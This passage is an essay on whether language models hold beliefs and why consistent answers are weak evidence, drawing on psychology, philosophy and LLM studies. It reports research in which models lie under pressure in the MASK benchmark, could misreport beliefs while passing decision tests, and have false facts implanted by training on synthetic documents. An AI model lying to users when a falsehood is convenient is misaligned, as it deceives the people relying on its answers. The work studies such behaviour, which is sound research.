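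The average of the two guesses was also more accurate than the first guess. If people had already used everything they knew in the first guess, the second would only have added noise, and averaging would have made the estimate less accurate. Vul and Pashler concluded that each guess resembles a sample from a range of values that the person considers possible. The delay probably helped because people had forgotten their first guess and were less likely to stay close to it.

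Other researchers had limited success reproducing the effect, so Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, registered their plans in advance and repeated both versions of the experiment. The average of the two guesses was again more accurate than either guess alone. A McGraw Hill teaching exercise on the study reaches the same conclusion by comparing the squared errors.

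A person can hold one uncertain view and express it as two different numbers. *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* builds a theory of confidence on this idea. In this theory, a person's probability for an outcome is their tendency to produce that outcome when sampling from an internal model of the situation. A language model's answer distribution looks like an example, since it describes the model's tendency to produce each answer.

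Whether a tendency counts as confidence depends on the internal model behind it and on how it guides other inferences and actions. A repeat test measures neither. A loaded die also tends to produce certain results, but it has no opinion about them. Improved accuracy from averaging repeated answers is weak evidence too, because the average of two thermometer readings is usually more accurate than a single reading.

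### Why liars can be consistent

Even if a model has beliefs, its stable answers may not express them. Research on repeated interviews gives little support to the idea that consistency is a sign of honesty. Many people still treat it as one, and lawyers try to discredit witnesses by pointing out contradictions.

Granhag and Stromwall (2001), in *Deception Detection Based on Repeated Interrogations*, had 24 students watch a staged event and then questioned each of them three times over 11 days. Half told the truth and half lied. Neither the interrogators nor 144 observers were good at telling them apart, and observers who saw all three interrogations did no better than those who saw one. Observers did improve if they made a judgement after the first interrogation and another after seeing the rest.

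The same researchers think this happens because liars, who know that a contradiction could expose them, memorise a story and repeat it. People telling the truth rely on memory, which rebuilds an event each time and may add or drop details. In one of their later experiments, 11-year-olds who had only imagined a magic show gave more consistent accounts of it a week later than children who had seen one.

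*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. Liars' separate statements were 0.05 standard deviations less consistent with each other than truth-tellers' were, with fairly strong evidence that there is no real difference. Liars' statements were also 1.38 standard deviations less consistent with outside evidence. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen liar would be less consistent than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 51% of the time in the first comparison and 84% in the second.

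Most of these experiments use students who lie because a researcher asked them to, so the figures may differ for real suspects. Even so, the difference between the two kinds of consistency is very large.

A language model could repeat a false answer across conversations even though a context reset prevents it from remembering what it said before. If its training or a system prompt leads it to give that answer, the same cause is present in every new conversation. Its answers could then be as steady as an honest model's, so comparing them with a reliable source would be a better test than asking again.

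Questions that a liar hasn't prepared for also help. Leins and colleagues (2012) had people describe a room twice, and liars were easier to tell from truth-tellers when they had to switch between words and a drawing than when they used the same form both times. The truth-tellers had done tasks in the room, so they had a richer memory of it. Similarly, asking a model for the same fact in a different kind of task would test more than repeating the question exactly.

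### What philosophers require of a belief

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Eric Schwitzgebel, 2002) treats belief as a pattern of dispositions, or tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways. Someone who believes that Sugeno won the prize tends to name him when asked, object when a friend credits Yamasaki, conclude that Sugeno has won at least one engineering prize, and feel surprised to learn otherwise. A believer has to show more than one of these tendencies, but not all of them.

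This leaves room for cases where "yes" and "no" are both poor answers to whether someone believes something. Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) includes the example of gradually forgetting an acquaintance's surname. At some point a person might recognise the name in a list but be unable to recall it. There may be no precise moment when the belief disappears, and no hidden fact about whether the person still holds it.

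Someone with an in-between belief acts like a believer in some situations and not in others. This is different from being 80% sure, because someone who is 80% sure may act that way in every situation, accepting the same bets and giving the same odds. A model that names Sugeno in four of five replies could be in either condition. To find out which, a researcher would have to go beyond the original question, for example by asking which prizes Sugeno has won, having the model correct a biography of Yamasaki, or setting a task that depends on knowing the winner.

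Schwitzgebel's account also includes feelings. If models feel nothing, they can match only part of the pattern, however well they do on these tasks. Whether a partial match should be called a "belief" then depends partly on what people want to use the word for.

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose more technical standards in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They give four requirements for counting a pattern in a model's internal activity as representing a belief, and a pattern can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

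- **Accuracy:** the pattern should generally mark true claims as true on subjects where the model can be expected to know the answer. Single false beliefs are allowed, but a pattern with no relation to the truth gives no reason to interpret it as belief.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logic and probability. If it marks "Sugeno won" as 80% likely, it should mark "Sugeno did not win" as 20% likely.
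- **Uniformity:** the same pattern should do this for different subjects, so that researchers don't need one decoding rule for prizes and another for geography.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the pattern when it produces its output.

A repeat test checks none of these requirements, because it doesn't look inside the model and asks only one question at a time. The use requirement is especially demanding, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. To test it, researchers would have to change the internal pattern and see whether the model's answers and decisions change with it.

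In *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models* (2024), Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that when researchers attribute degrees of confidence to a model, they generally mean it literally. Keeling and Street think it is at least plausible that models have degrees of confidence, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also warn that even if models do have them, the usual ways of measuring them, which include counting how often repeated answers agree, may not track them.

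The temperature setting shows why this is a serious concern. If a model answers with a single token and names Sugeno 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will do so 94% of the time at 0.5 and 67% at 2. The model's scores are identical in all three cases, so it isn't obvious which percentage, if any, is its confidence. Choosing a temperature of 1 because it leaves the trained probabilities unchanged would still need justification, since later training can also concentrate a model's answers without adding any knowledge.

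To satisfy Keeling and Street, researchers would need a reason to think that answer frequency varies with the internal state they want to measure. Calibration isn't enough, because it compares answer frequencies with how often the answers are correct, not with anything inside the model. Answer frequency would be stronger evidence of that state if it also predicted which bets the model accepts, when it looks something up, and how much its answers change after it sees new evidence.

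### Does the belief belong to a character?

All of these positions assume that the beliefs in question would belong to a single thing. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds dispute this in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They describe a chatbot as playing a character, and the underlying model as maintaining many possible characters that fit the conversation so far. Each new piece of text rules some of them out.

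Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object at the start and answers every question about that object. A model can say it has thought of an object without having chosen one, in which case each answer only narrows the set of objects it could name. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the model names one that fits its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well.

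The forum post *GPT-3, belief, and consistency* (skybrian, 2020) makes a similar point about GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. It compares asking what GPT-3 believes to asking what a library believes. A library can hold two books that contradict each other, and nothing requires them to agree. The post suggests that GPT-3 might appear to believe the earth is round when it continues a school science text and flat when it continues a rant. It offers no experiment, and a commenter pointed out that the claim needed testing.

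The twenty-questions example is less convincing when applied to facts. Nothing in the game fixes the object before the model names it, but training may have fixed a prize winner's name in the model before anyone asked. If the model names Sugeno whichever character it plays, the answer looks less like a feature of the character. Shanahan and colleagues accept that such differences matter, and suggest that regenerated replies will vary widely in meaning when a model is making something up, but very little when it is giving a false answer "in good faith", for instance because its training data is out of date.

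They hold, though, that even a good-faith answer belongs to the character. A new conversation usually starts with the same helpful assistant, so stable answers may show only that the same character appeared each time. A better test would keep the question but change the character, and would separate what the model makes a character say from the information it uses to play that character. To play a flat-earther convincingly, for example, a model may need accurate information about what flat-earthers get wrong.

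### "The answers change, so there is no belief"

This inference fails whenever the underlying state is uncertain. Jenke and King told people the odds, and about half still varied their choices. Someone with a settled 80% confidence in one name, who must give a single name and picks each as often as they think it is right, will contradict an earlier answer 32% of the time. A model whose state corresponded to the same confidence could do the same when sampled at temperature 1.

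In such a case, the proportion of answers should stay stable. Suppose a model names Sugeno in 80 of 100 replies on Monday and 79 of 100 on Tuesday, and a harmless rewording leaves the figure near 80. The individual replies vary, but the model's tendency to name Sugeno is steady. If the rewording instead leads the model to name Yamasaki in 80% of replies, it is much harder to describe the model as holding one uncertain view about the prize.

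Even that wouldn't prove that the model has no belief. The new wording might have led it to interpret the question differently or consider different things, as happened with the teacher. But the more the proportions depend on things irrelevant to the answer, such as the order of the options, the weaker the case for a belief.

### "The answer never changes, so there is a belief"

A program that only prints "Michio Sugeno" will pass any repeat test. It will also print that name when someone asks for the capital of France, so one different question is enough to show that its answer doesn't depend on what was asked.

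A lookup table is harder to detect, because it could list the Rosenblatt winners by year and include hundreds of rewordings of each question. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. Such a machine would behave intelligently in any test of that length, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because whoever wrote the table had done all the thinking.

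Language models aren't lookup tables of this kind, because there are far too many possible conversations to store and models regularly answer questions no one has asked before. But a model could still handle one fact much as a table does. It might have a strong link from "Rosenblatt Award 2010" to "Sugeno" and nothing that connects the name to other questions about the prize. Its answer would be stable, and repeating the exact question any number of times would not distinguish this link from a fact the model can use in reasoning.

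People also memorise isolated facts like this, such as a date for an exam that they can't connect to anything else. On Schwitzgebel's account, these are good candidates for in-between belief. The lookup table therefore shows that stability isn't enough for belief, but not that models lack beliefs in general.

### The sceptics' strongest case

The best sceptical argument is that training on text would produce accurate, stable answers whether or not the model believed anything, so it applies even to reliable models. A system that predicts documents will name Sugeno every time if nearly every document about the prize does, and its answers will vary if the documents disagree. This explains the results of the repeat test without assuming that the model has beliefs.

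The sceptic can also explain the cases that trouble a defender of belief. We would expect a system that predicts text to give different answers in different voices, to repeat popular myths and, in a game of twenty questions, to name an object it never chose. A defender has to explain each of these as role play, error or uncertainty.

Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a believer, in the full sense of the word, must be able to check claims against the world and change its mind in response. A model that only continues text cannot do this. On this view, when it writes "I was wrong", it is producing another likely continuation rather than correcting a belief.

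This is a strong reason not to infer belief from repetition, but a weaker argument that models have no beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reply in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that training a system to predict text doesn't determine how it does so. Keeping track of what is true may be one of the best ways to predict what people will write, just as evolution selected animals for survival and some came to have accurate beliefs. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model does this.

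The point about checking claims against the world also applies less well to current agents than to GPT-3. An agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and changes its approach is doing something that at least resembles revising a belief. If the agent's internal record of what is true changes with the evidence, and its later actions depend on that record, a sceptic who says the error message is only more text in the transcript needs to explain what else belief requires.

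## Experiments that test belief beyond repetition

When a researcher repeats a question exactly, only the random draw changes. Several recent experiments change something else, such as the pressure on the model, what other models appear to think, or the decision that depends on the answer. They then check whether the original answer still guides what the model writes. Answers that stay the same every time the question is repeated often fail these tests.

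### Pressure to say something false

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answer to a neutral question with what it says when a false answer would be more convenient. If the two conflict, the second counts as a lie. This separates honesty from accuracy, because a model that wrongly believes Yamasaki won the Rosenblatt Award and says so under pressure is inaccurate but not lying.

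The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each has a "pressure prompt" written by a person, such as a request to draft a press statement for a client who would prefer a different fact. The researchers first have to establish what the model believes. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a page by one of the benchmark's developers, explains the procedure using the question of whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The researchers ask the model this question three separate times. If the answers agree, they ask two related questions, once each, whose answers should fit with the first. If any answers are inconsistent, the test records "no belief", and the model can't be counted as lying on that example.

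MASK adds two related questions to a repeat test. They can expose an answer that the model gives reliably but doesn't connect to anything else. However, two questions are only a light check, and the benchmark uses them only for yes/no propositions. For numerical propositions, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, three answers that agree count as a belief. According to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's replication, 274 of the 1,000 public examples have no belief questions. Their prompts state the relevant fact, and the benchmark assumes that the model believes it.

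GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of examples and was honest on 21.8%. On the remaining third, it either avoided committing itself or had no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% and Grok 2 on 63.0%. To check the automatic scoring, Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched it 86.4% of the time. That agreement is high enough to show that lying was common, but not to rank models a few points apart.

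### Why a stricter test finds fewer lies

The main honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples on which the model lied. Examples with no belief stay in the total and count as not lying, so a stricter consistency rule makes models look more honest.

Suppose a model says something false under pressure on 60 of 100 questions, and gives its usual answer to each neutral question 90% of the time. According to the earlier threshold table, about 73 questions pass a rule requiring three matching answers, and 59 pass one requiring five. The same behavior under pressure therefore counts as about 44 lies under the first rule and 35 under the second.

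The effect is large for weak models. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest lying rate in the full results, at 13.1%, which gives it a better honesty score than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it was honest on only 13.9% of examples. On the other 73% it was evasive or had no consistent belief, which most people wouldn't call honesty.

The consistency checks also affect the paper's best-known finding, that models trained with more computing power lie more (a rank correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty). Larger models pass the checks more often, so more of their answers can be counted as lies. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples where a model showed no consistent belief, the correlation was weaker but still negative.

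The documentation for *MASK* in Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests, gives a default tolerance of 0.05 for treating numerical answers as consistent, which presumably means 5%. If so, a model that said the poverty rate was 11.4% when asked neutrally and 11.8% under pressure would not be counted as lying, but one that said 12.5% under pressure would. Narrowing the tolerance would lower the lying rate because fewer sets of neutral answers would agree, but it would also raise the rate because more statements under pressure would conflict with the neutral answers that did agree.

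Under the "tolerant" rule in the same documentation, only a direct contradiction on the related questions rules out a belief, and an unclear reply has no effect. According to the replication preview, an earlier version of this code was stricter than the original benchmark until a user noticed. Scores are therefore comparable only if they were produced under the same rule.

### Ten runs under pressure

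Ren and colleagues also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the model as lying on an example if it lied in any run. GPT-4o's lying rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 23.5% to 46.7%.

These runs repeat the pressure prompt instead of the neutral question, so they measure how reliably the model stays honest and don't show how stable its belief is. The rate has to rise with the number of runs, because a single lie in any of them is enough to count.

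GPT-4o's lies were concentrated in particular examples. If it had a 44.5% chance of lying on every example, independently each time, it would have lied at least once in ten attempts on 99.7% of them, but it did so on only 63.0%. On the rest, either it was honest or evasive every time or the test had found no belief to contradict. A single run therefore predicted fairly well what GPT-4o would do on the same prompt again.

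### Newer scores

The models in the paper are old. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives more recent scores for four open models, including Code World Model (CWM), Meta's model for programming. The second column of figures leaves out examples with no identifiable belief.

| Model | Honesty score | Without "no belief" examples |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| CWM, judged on reasoning and answer | 62.7% | 55.5% |
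| Llama 4 Maverick | 53.5% | 49.8% |
| CWM, judged on answer only | 52.6% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52.0% | 48.4% |

CWM's score without these examples is about 11 points higher when the automatic judge can also read its reasoning. The reasoning often contains the true fact even when the final answer doesn't, so a user who sees only the answer gets the less honest version. When judged on answers alone, CWM scores slightly above Qwen3-Coder in the first column and below it in the second. The gap in the first column is well within the margin of error, but the change in order shows how the treatment of missing beliefs can affect a ranking.

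Some newer proprietary models do much better. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses the 500 private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scores 95.3% for honesty, compared with 72.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The replication preview covers seven models newer than those in the paper. Most followed the old pattern, in which larger models lie more, but two were far more honest than that pattern predicts. The preview doesn't name them or give scores.

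MASK can't show that the neutral answer is sincere. If training had led a model to give the same false answer everywhere, the two answers would match, and MASK would classify the model as honest but mistaken. There is some evidence that the lies it finds are real. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements in a follow-up designed to take it out of its role, and its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. The model may have been playing a more candid character in the follow-up, but it evidently still had the information that its earlier statement contradicted.

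### Whether the model also knows related facts

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model, answered correctly all 30 times they asked at a temperature of 0.7. They then showed the model a conversation in which other AI systems had all given the same plausible wrong answer. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

They attribute this to some facts being isolated in the model while others belong to a network of related knowledge. To measure this, they built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight related questions. Some are about an attribute of the right answer, some are about a logical consequence, and some require the model to pick the right answer out of similar ones using a different clue. For the Rosenblatt question, a related question might be whether Sugeno worked on fuzzy logic. Three people reviewed each related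 question, and it stayed in the set if at least two approved it.

If the model answers the main question correctly with frequency *p̂*₀ and related question *i* with frequency *p̂*ᵢ, the neighbor-consistency score for *m* related questions is

$$S_{\text{NCB}}=\hat p_0\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p_i^{\,1/m}$$

The product is a geometric mean, so one bad result can lower it sharply. Suppose a model always names Sugeno and gets four related questions right 100%, 90%, 90% and 50% of the time. Its score is 0.80. If the 50% were 10%, the score would be 0.53, and if it were zero, the score would be zero.

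Among the facts that each model had answered with perfect consistency, Xu and colleagues compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. Accuracy in both groups was at least 99% before any interference. The interference came from other AI systems in one kind of test and from a cited source, such as a blog or a journal, in the other. The table shows accuracy after the interference, first for the low-scoring facts and then for the high-scoring ones.

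| Model | Other AI systems | Cited source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74%, 84% | 79%, 87% |
| Qwen3-30B | 71%, 82% | 75%, 85% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 77%, 88% | 78%, 87% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71%, 81% | 80%, 88% |

In all eight comparisons, accuracy fell 8 to 11 points less on the high-scoring facts, though it still fell by 11% to 19%. A repeat test would not have shown this difference, because the model gave the right answer every time in both groups.

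### Reconciling 33.8% with the main results

The pilot figure is hard to reconcile with this table, because the same model kept at least 71% accuracy in the main experiment but only 33.8% in the pilot.

The amount of interference can't explain the gap, even though the table uses a single piece of misleading context and the pilot used several AI systems that all agreed. When Xu and colleagues made the other systems unanimous in the main experiment, Qwen3-30B still got 62% of the low-scoring facts and 81% of the high-scoring ones right. Accuracy stayed at about 60% and 80% when they raised the number of opposing systems to ten.

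The paper offers no other explanation. The two experiments used different selections of questions, and perhaps different prompts. The main results also leave out replies that gave no answer, so the pilot's figure would be lower if it counted those as wrong. The 60% to 80% figures come from the better-documented experiment, so they are a safer guide to how far these answers can be moved than the paper's most striking number, 33.8%.

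### Is it a mistake to listen to others?

Changing an answer because others disagree isn't necessarily a sign of weak belief. Suppose there are two candidates for the prize, and a person is 95% sure of one. They then hear from other people who are each right 80% of the time and who formed their views independently. One contrary opinion should lower the person's confidence to 83%, two to 54% and three to 23%, so a reasonable person would switch after the third.

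This is a serious objection to any test that treats resistance as the mark of belief. Xu and colleagues told the model in the prompt that it was taking part in a collaborative task to verify knowledge, which gave it some reason to trust the others. Accuracy also recovered markedly when one of the six other systems gave the right answer, as we would expect if the model was treating their answers as evidence.

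The objection is weaker in the other half of the experiment, where the added context was true but irrelevant. In one case, a model always answered correctly that Queen Emma had co-founded a hospital in Hawaii, although it denied that she was remembered as the founder of a hospital there. After seeing another participant's statement that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom, the model changed its answer to Queen Victoria. That statement was not evidence about the hospital, so the change looks more like distraction than open-mindedness.

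A single contrary opinion also had more effect than it should have on a well-founded belief. In the calculation above, one such opinion isn't enough to change the answer, but Qwen3-30B lost more than a quarter of its correct answers on low-scoring facts after one piece of interference. The model could be giving too much weight to what others say, as Gemma did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. It could also have been much less certain than its 30 identical answers suggested, which is possible at a temperature of 0.7.

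Many of the changed answers were easy to reverse. When the researchers asked Qwen3-30B to reconsider its reply, the drop on low-scoring facts shrank from 28.8% to 16.0%. Reasoning step by step before answering was less reliable. It increased the same model's drop on high-scoring facts from 14.6% to 33.9% when the sources were misleading.

The neighbor score may partly measure how familiar a topic is. On a ten-point scale of popularity, the high-scoring facts had a median of about 7 and the low-scoring ones about 4. A well-known fact probably appears more often in a model's training data, which could make the model's answer harder to change even if the related facts have no effect. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare equally popular facts with different neighbor scores.

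The score also counts only true answers. A model that firmly believed Yamasaki had won, and answered every related question accordingly, would score zero. The score therefore measures well-connected knowledge rather than belief in general. Computing it requires an answer key for the main question and all the related ones.

### Asking for a secret choice

Training can establish a fact in a model, but not a choice the model makes during a conversation. Shanahan and colleagues' twenty-questions argument predicts that a model can say it has chosen an object without having settled on one. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; first presented as a poster at a 2025 workshop) tested this prediction.

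Researchers gave a model a list of ten numbers or ten objects and told it to choose one in secret. A second model then tried to identify the choice by asking yes/no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and, only in the copy, asked the first model which item it had chosen. The main conversation continued without that question, so the model never saw which item it had named in the copy.

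Repeating the question in a new conversation would not test this, because each conversation calls for a new choice. A model can pick 35 in one and 72 in the next without being inconsistent. Copying a conversation keeps the supposed choice in place, so a different answer in a copy is evidence that the model had not made one. Luo and colleagues also set the temperature to zero where they could, which rules out ordinary random sampling as the cause of the difference.

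The table shows how often the named item changed from one turn to the next.

| Model | Numbers | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

For each of these models, the item changed at least once in 94% or more of conversations. Reasoning had no consistent effect. Claude's reasoning mode couldn't run at a temperature of zero, so some of its changes may be due to sampling.

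Claude changed its answer 100% of the time on numbers. A model choosing at random from ten items each time would repeat its previous answer in about a tenth of cases. Changing every time suggests something more systematic, such as a tendency to avoid numbers that the questions had just mentioned. The paper doesn't explain the result.

Someone who saw only GPT-4o's yes/no answers in the game would have thought it was keeping to its choice. An automatic judge apparently found no contradictions in any of its conversations, even though the secret item changed in every one. (The paper defines the judge's score as the share of conversations without contradictions, but its discussion makes sense only if the score is the share with them.) Each new item could still fit the answers so far.

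Luo and colleagues describe the changes as "drift", as if the model had chosen an item and later moved to another. The results fit equally well with the simpler idea that it never chose an item and worked out a suitable one each time someone asked. Either way, the model's statement that it had made a choice was not a reliable sign that it was committed to one.

This isn't inevitable in language models. In a standard model, later text doesn't affect how the model processes earlier text, so if its internal activity had encoded a choice at the start, that information would have been available at every later turn. Luo and colleagues also reduced the changes by training Qwen2.5-14B to give the same probabilities each time they asked about its choice. Its rate of change on numbers fell from 37% to 14%, although the item still changed at least once in 95% of conversations.

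The experiment provides little evidence about whether models believe facts. A model that can't keep a secret number may still have a fixed answer about who won a prize, because that answer comes from training, not from a decision made during the conversation. The results matter more for plans, intentions or preferences that a model says it formed earlier in a conversation but never wrote down.

### Betting on a stated probability

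Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely should accept a bet on it at odds that imply 50%. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this. They used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. They asked seven models how likely each event was, then separately offered them bets on it.

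The best bet depends on the goal. For a model told to maximise the logarithm of its wealth, with a probability *p* for an event that the market prices at *q*, the best share of its money to bet on "yes" when *p* is higher than *q* is

$$\frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

With $100, a belief of 55.4% and a market price of 45.4%, the best bet is $18.30. Models could bet the wrong amount because of poor arithmetic, so the fairer test is whether they bet on the side their stated belief favored. No model did so more than 79% of the time under any version of the test, and the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more often than not.

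The models' bets agreed poorly with the probabilities they had stated, and misunderstanding how bets work doesn't explain this. When the event was a fair coin toss, every model except Gemma 2 9B chose the right side. The bets were also fairly stable. Across runs of the test with two different goals, the sides each model took had a correlation of 85% to 90%.

The design leaves another explanation open. The sample betting prompt shows the market's odds and tells the model to form its own estimate, while the sample belief prompt doesn't mention the odds. A model could sensibly change its estimate after learning what other forecasters think. But moving towards the market's estimate wouldn't by itself make the model change sides. If the model's first estimate was 60% and the market's was 45%, a revised estimate of 50% would still favor betting "yes", and only an estimate below 45% would change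 the bet. If the revised estimate was very close to the market's, though, a little randomness could push it to the other side.

Other differences between the prompts could matter more. The betting prompt let the model reason first, while one of the two belief measures required an immediate one-letter answer. The only worked example in the sample betting prompt was a bet on "yes", which may have encouraged models to choose that side. Such a bias could explain why the GPT models did worse than a coin toss. A cleaner experiment would show the odds in both prompts and include an example of each kind of bet.

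Another result in the same paper gives more support to answer frequency as a measure of belief. Pal and colleagues asked three open models several kinds of questions, then challenged their answers. They measured confidence in each answer as the share of 100 repeated answers that matched the original. If this share reflects something like belief, models should defend their high-frequency answers more often. They did, with average rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.68 across four sets of questions.

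This is one of the few direct signs that answer frequency predicts what a model does next, and not only whether it is right. But the relationship varied a lot. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.90 on predicting the output of code and 0.02 on difficult science questions. Confidence based on token probabilities was less dependable for two of the three models. On SimpleQA, Llama was more likely to abandon an answer when this confidence was high.

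### Decisions about patients

The betting study had to give models a goal, because the right bet depends on it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests that work without knowing the model's goal.

The researchers applied the tests to four medical problems, including heart disease and diabetes. In one context, a model read a patient's details and estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate context, it read the same details and decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers knew which patients had the condition, so they could compare the probability, the decision and the patient's true condition.

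The first test checks whether the stated probability contains all the information the model used to make its decision. If it does, then among patients for whom the model reports a 30% risk, those it diagnoses should be no more likely to be ill than the others. If 40% of those it diagnoses turn out to be ill, compared with 25% of the rest, the decision reflects information missing from the stated risk.

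The second test is whether, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model shifts towards the choices that make more sense when the patient is ill. It need not follow a strict cut-off.

Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, which gave 16 combinations of model and problem. All 16 failed the first test. On the second, the results were clearly positive in nine combinations and clearly negative in one, Llama 4 Scout on the problem about children with fever. The other six results were compatible with decisions that moved in the right direction or didn't move at all.

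The researchers also measured how much knowing the decision, in addition to the stated probability, improved their predictions of the outcome. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama but only 5% to 6% for the other models, and in several combinations the reduction was close to zero. Despite the failed first test, the stronger models' stated probabilities were an incomplete but useful summary of whatever guided their decisions.

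Noise in the stated probabilities could account for some of these failures. Suppose a model's estimate for the same patient varies between 25% and 35% across contexts. The decision, made in another context, then provides a second noisy reading of that patient, and two noisy readings usually predict better than one. The stated probability would therefore fail the test even if the model left nothing out of it. Asking for the estimate repeatedly and averaging the answers before applying the test would show how much of the failure comes from noise.

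Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities were consistent with each other. If a model thinks that half of a group of patients smoke, and gives smokers a 30% risk and non-smokers a 10% risk, its estimate for the group should be 20%. The models' errors on this check were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical model, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here. Pal and colleagues found a similar weakness when they gave models new information about patients. For six of the seven models, the updated probability of diabetes was a worse prediction than the model's original one.

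Passing both decision tests would show only that a model behaves like some roughly rational agent that holds the stated belief. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated enough model could misreport its beliefs and still pass. But a failure shows that no roughly rational agent could hold exactly the stated belief and make those decisions.

### Facts added by training

Researchers can't easily tell how a model learned an ordinary fact or how deeply that fact is embedded. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Believe It or Not* by adding false facts to models and then testing how deeply the models believe them.

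Suppose training has taught a model that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model can pass a repeat test by stating the false law every time. Slocum and colleagues test whether a model also uses the false fact in related problems, including rough estimates several steps removed from it. In the gravity example, the model would have to work out, without being reminded of the law, that doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth, not a quarter. The researchers also challenge the model directly and ask it to examine its answer critically. Finally, they use probes to check whether the model's internal activity represents the false fact the same way it represents facts learned normally.

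Telling the model the fact in a prompt didn't produce deep belief, and neither did editing the model's internal weights directly. Training on many artificial documents that treat the fact as true often did. The resulting beliefs behaved much like ordinary knowledge in all three kinds of test, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world. Those beliefs broke down under scrutiny, and the probes could distinguish them from ordinary knowledge.

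A repeat test can't detect these differences, because an instruction in every prompt could keep the false answer as steady as thorough training does. They appear when the model has to apply or defend the fact. The probes add a check that doesn't depend on what the model says, but they don't test Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement.

Xu and colleagues measured this gap in a training experiment. They taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 true facts it had got wrong, using three methods. One used many rewordings of the question and answer, and another added supporting evidence. The third further trained the model from the rewordings method to give the same answer whatever text came before the question. The table shows accuracy without interference, then with interference from other AI systems and from cited sources.

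| Training | No interference | Other AI systems | Cited sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| Rewordings | 92% | 20% | 42% |
| Supporting evidence | 85% | 31% | 36% |
| Same answer in any context | 93% | 58% | 63% |

After training on rewordings, the model would have done well on a repeat test, even with reworded questions, but misleading context removed most of its correct answers about the newly taught facts. The same model kept at least 74% of the facts from its original training, even those with low neighbor scores. The new facts were therefore much more fragile than old ones that looked equally stable.

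The third method did much better under interference, but the model may not have believed the facts more deeply. Xu and colleagues had trained it to ignore the surrounding text, which is most of what the interference tests measure. They warn that the same technique could make a model hold on to false information when someone corrects it. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on these tests, so a fair test of belief would also need to check that the model responds to good evidence.
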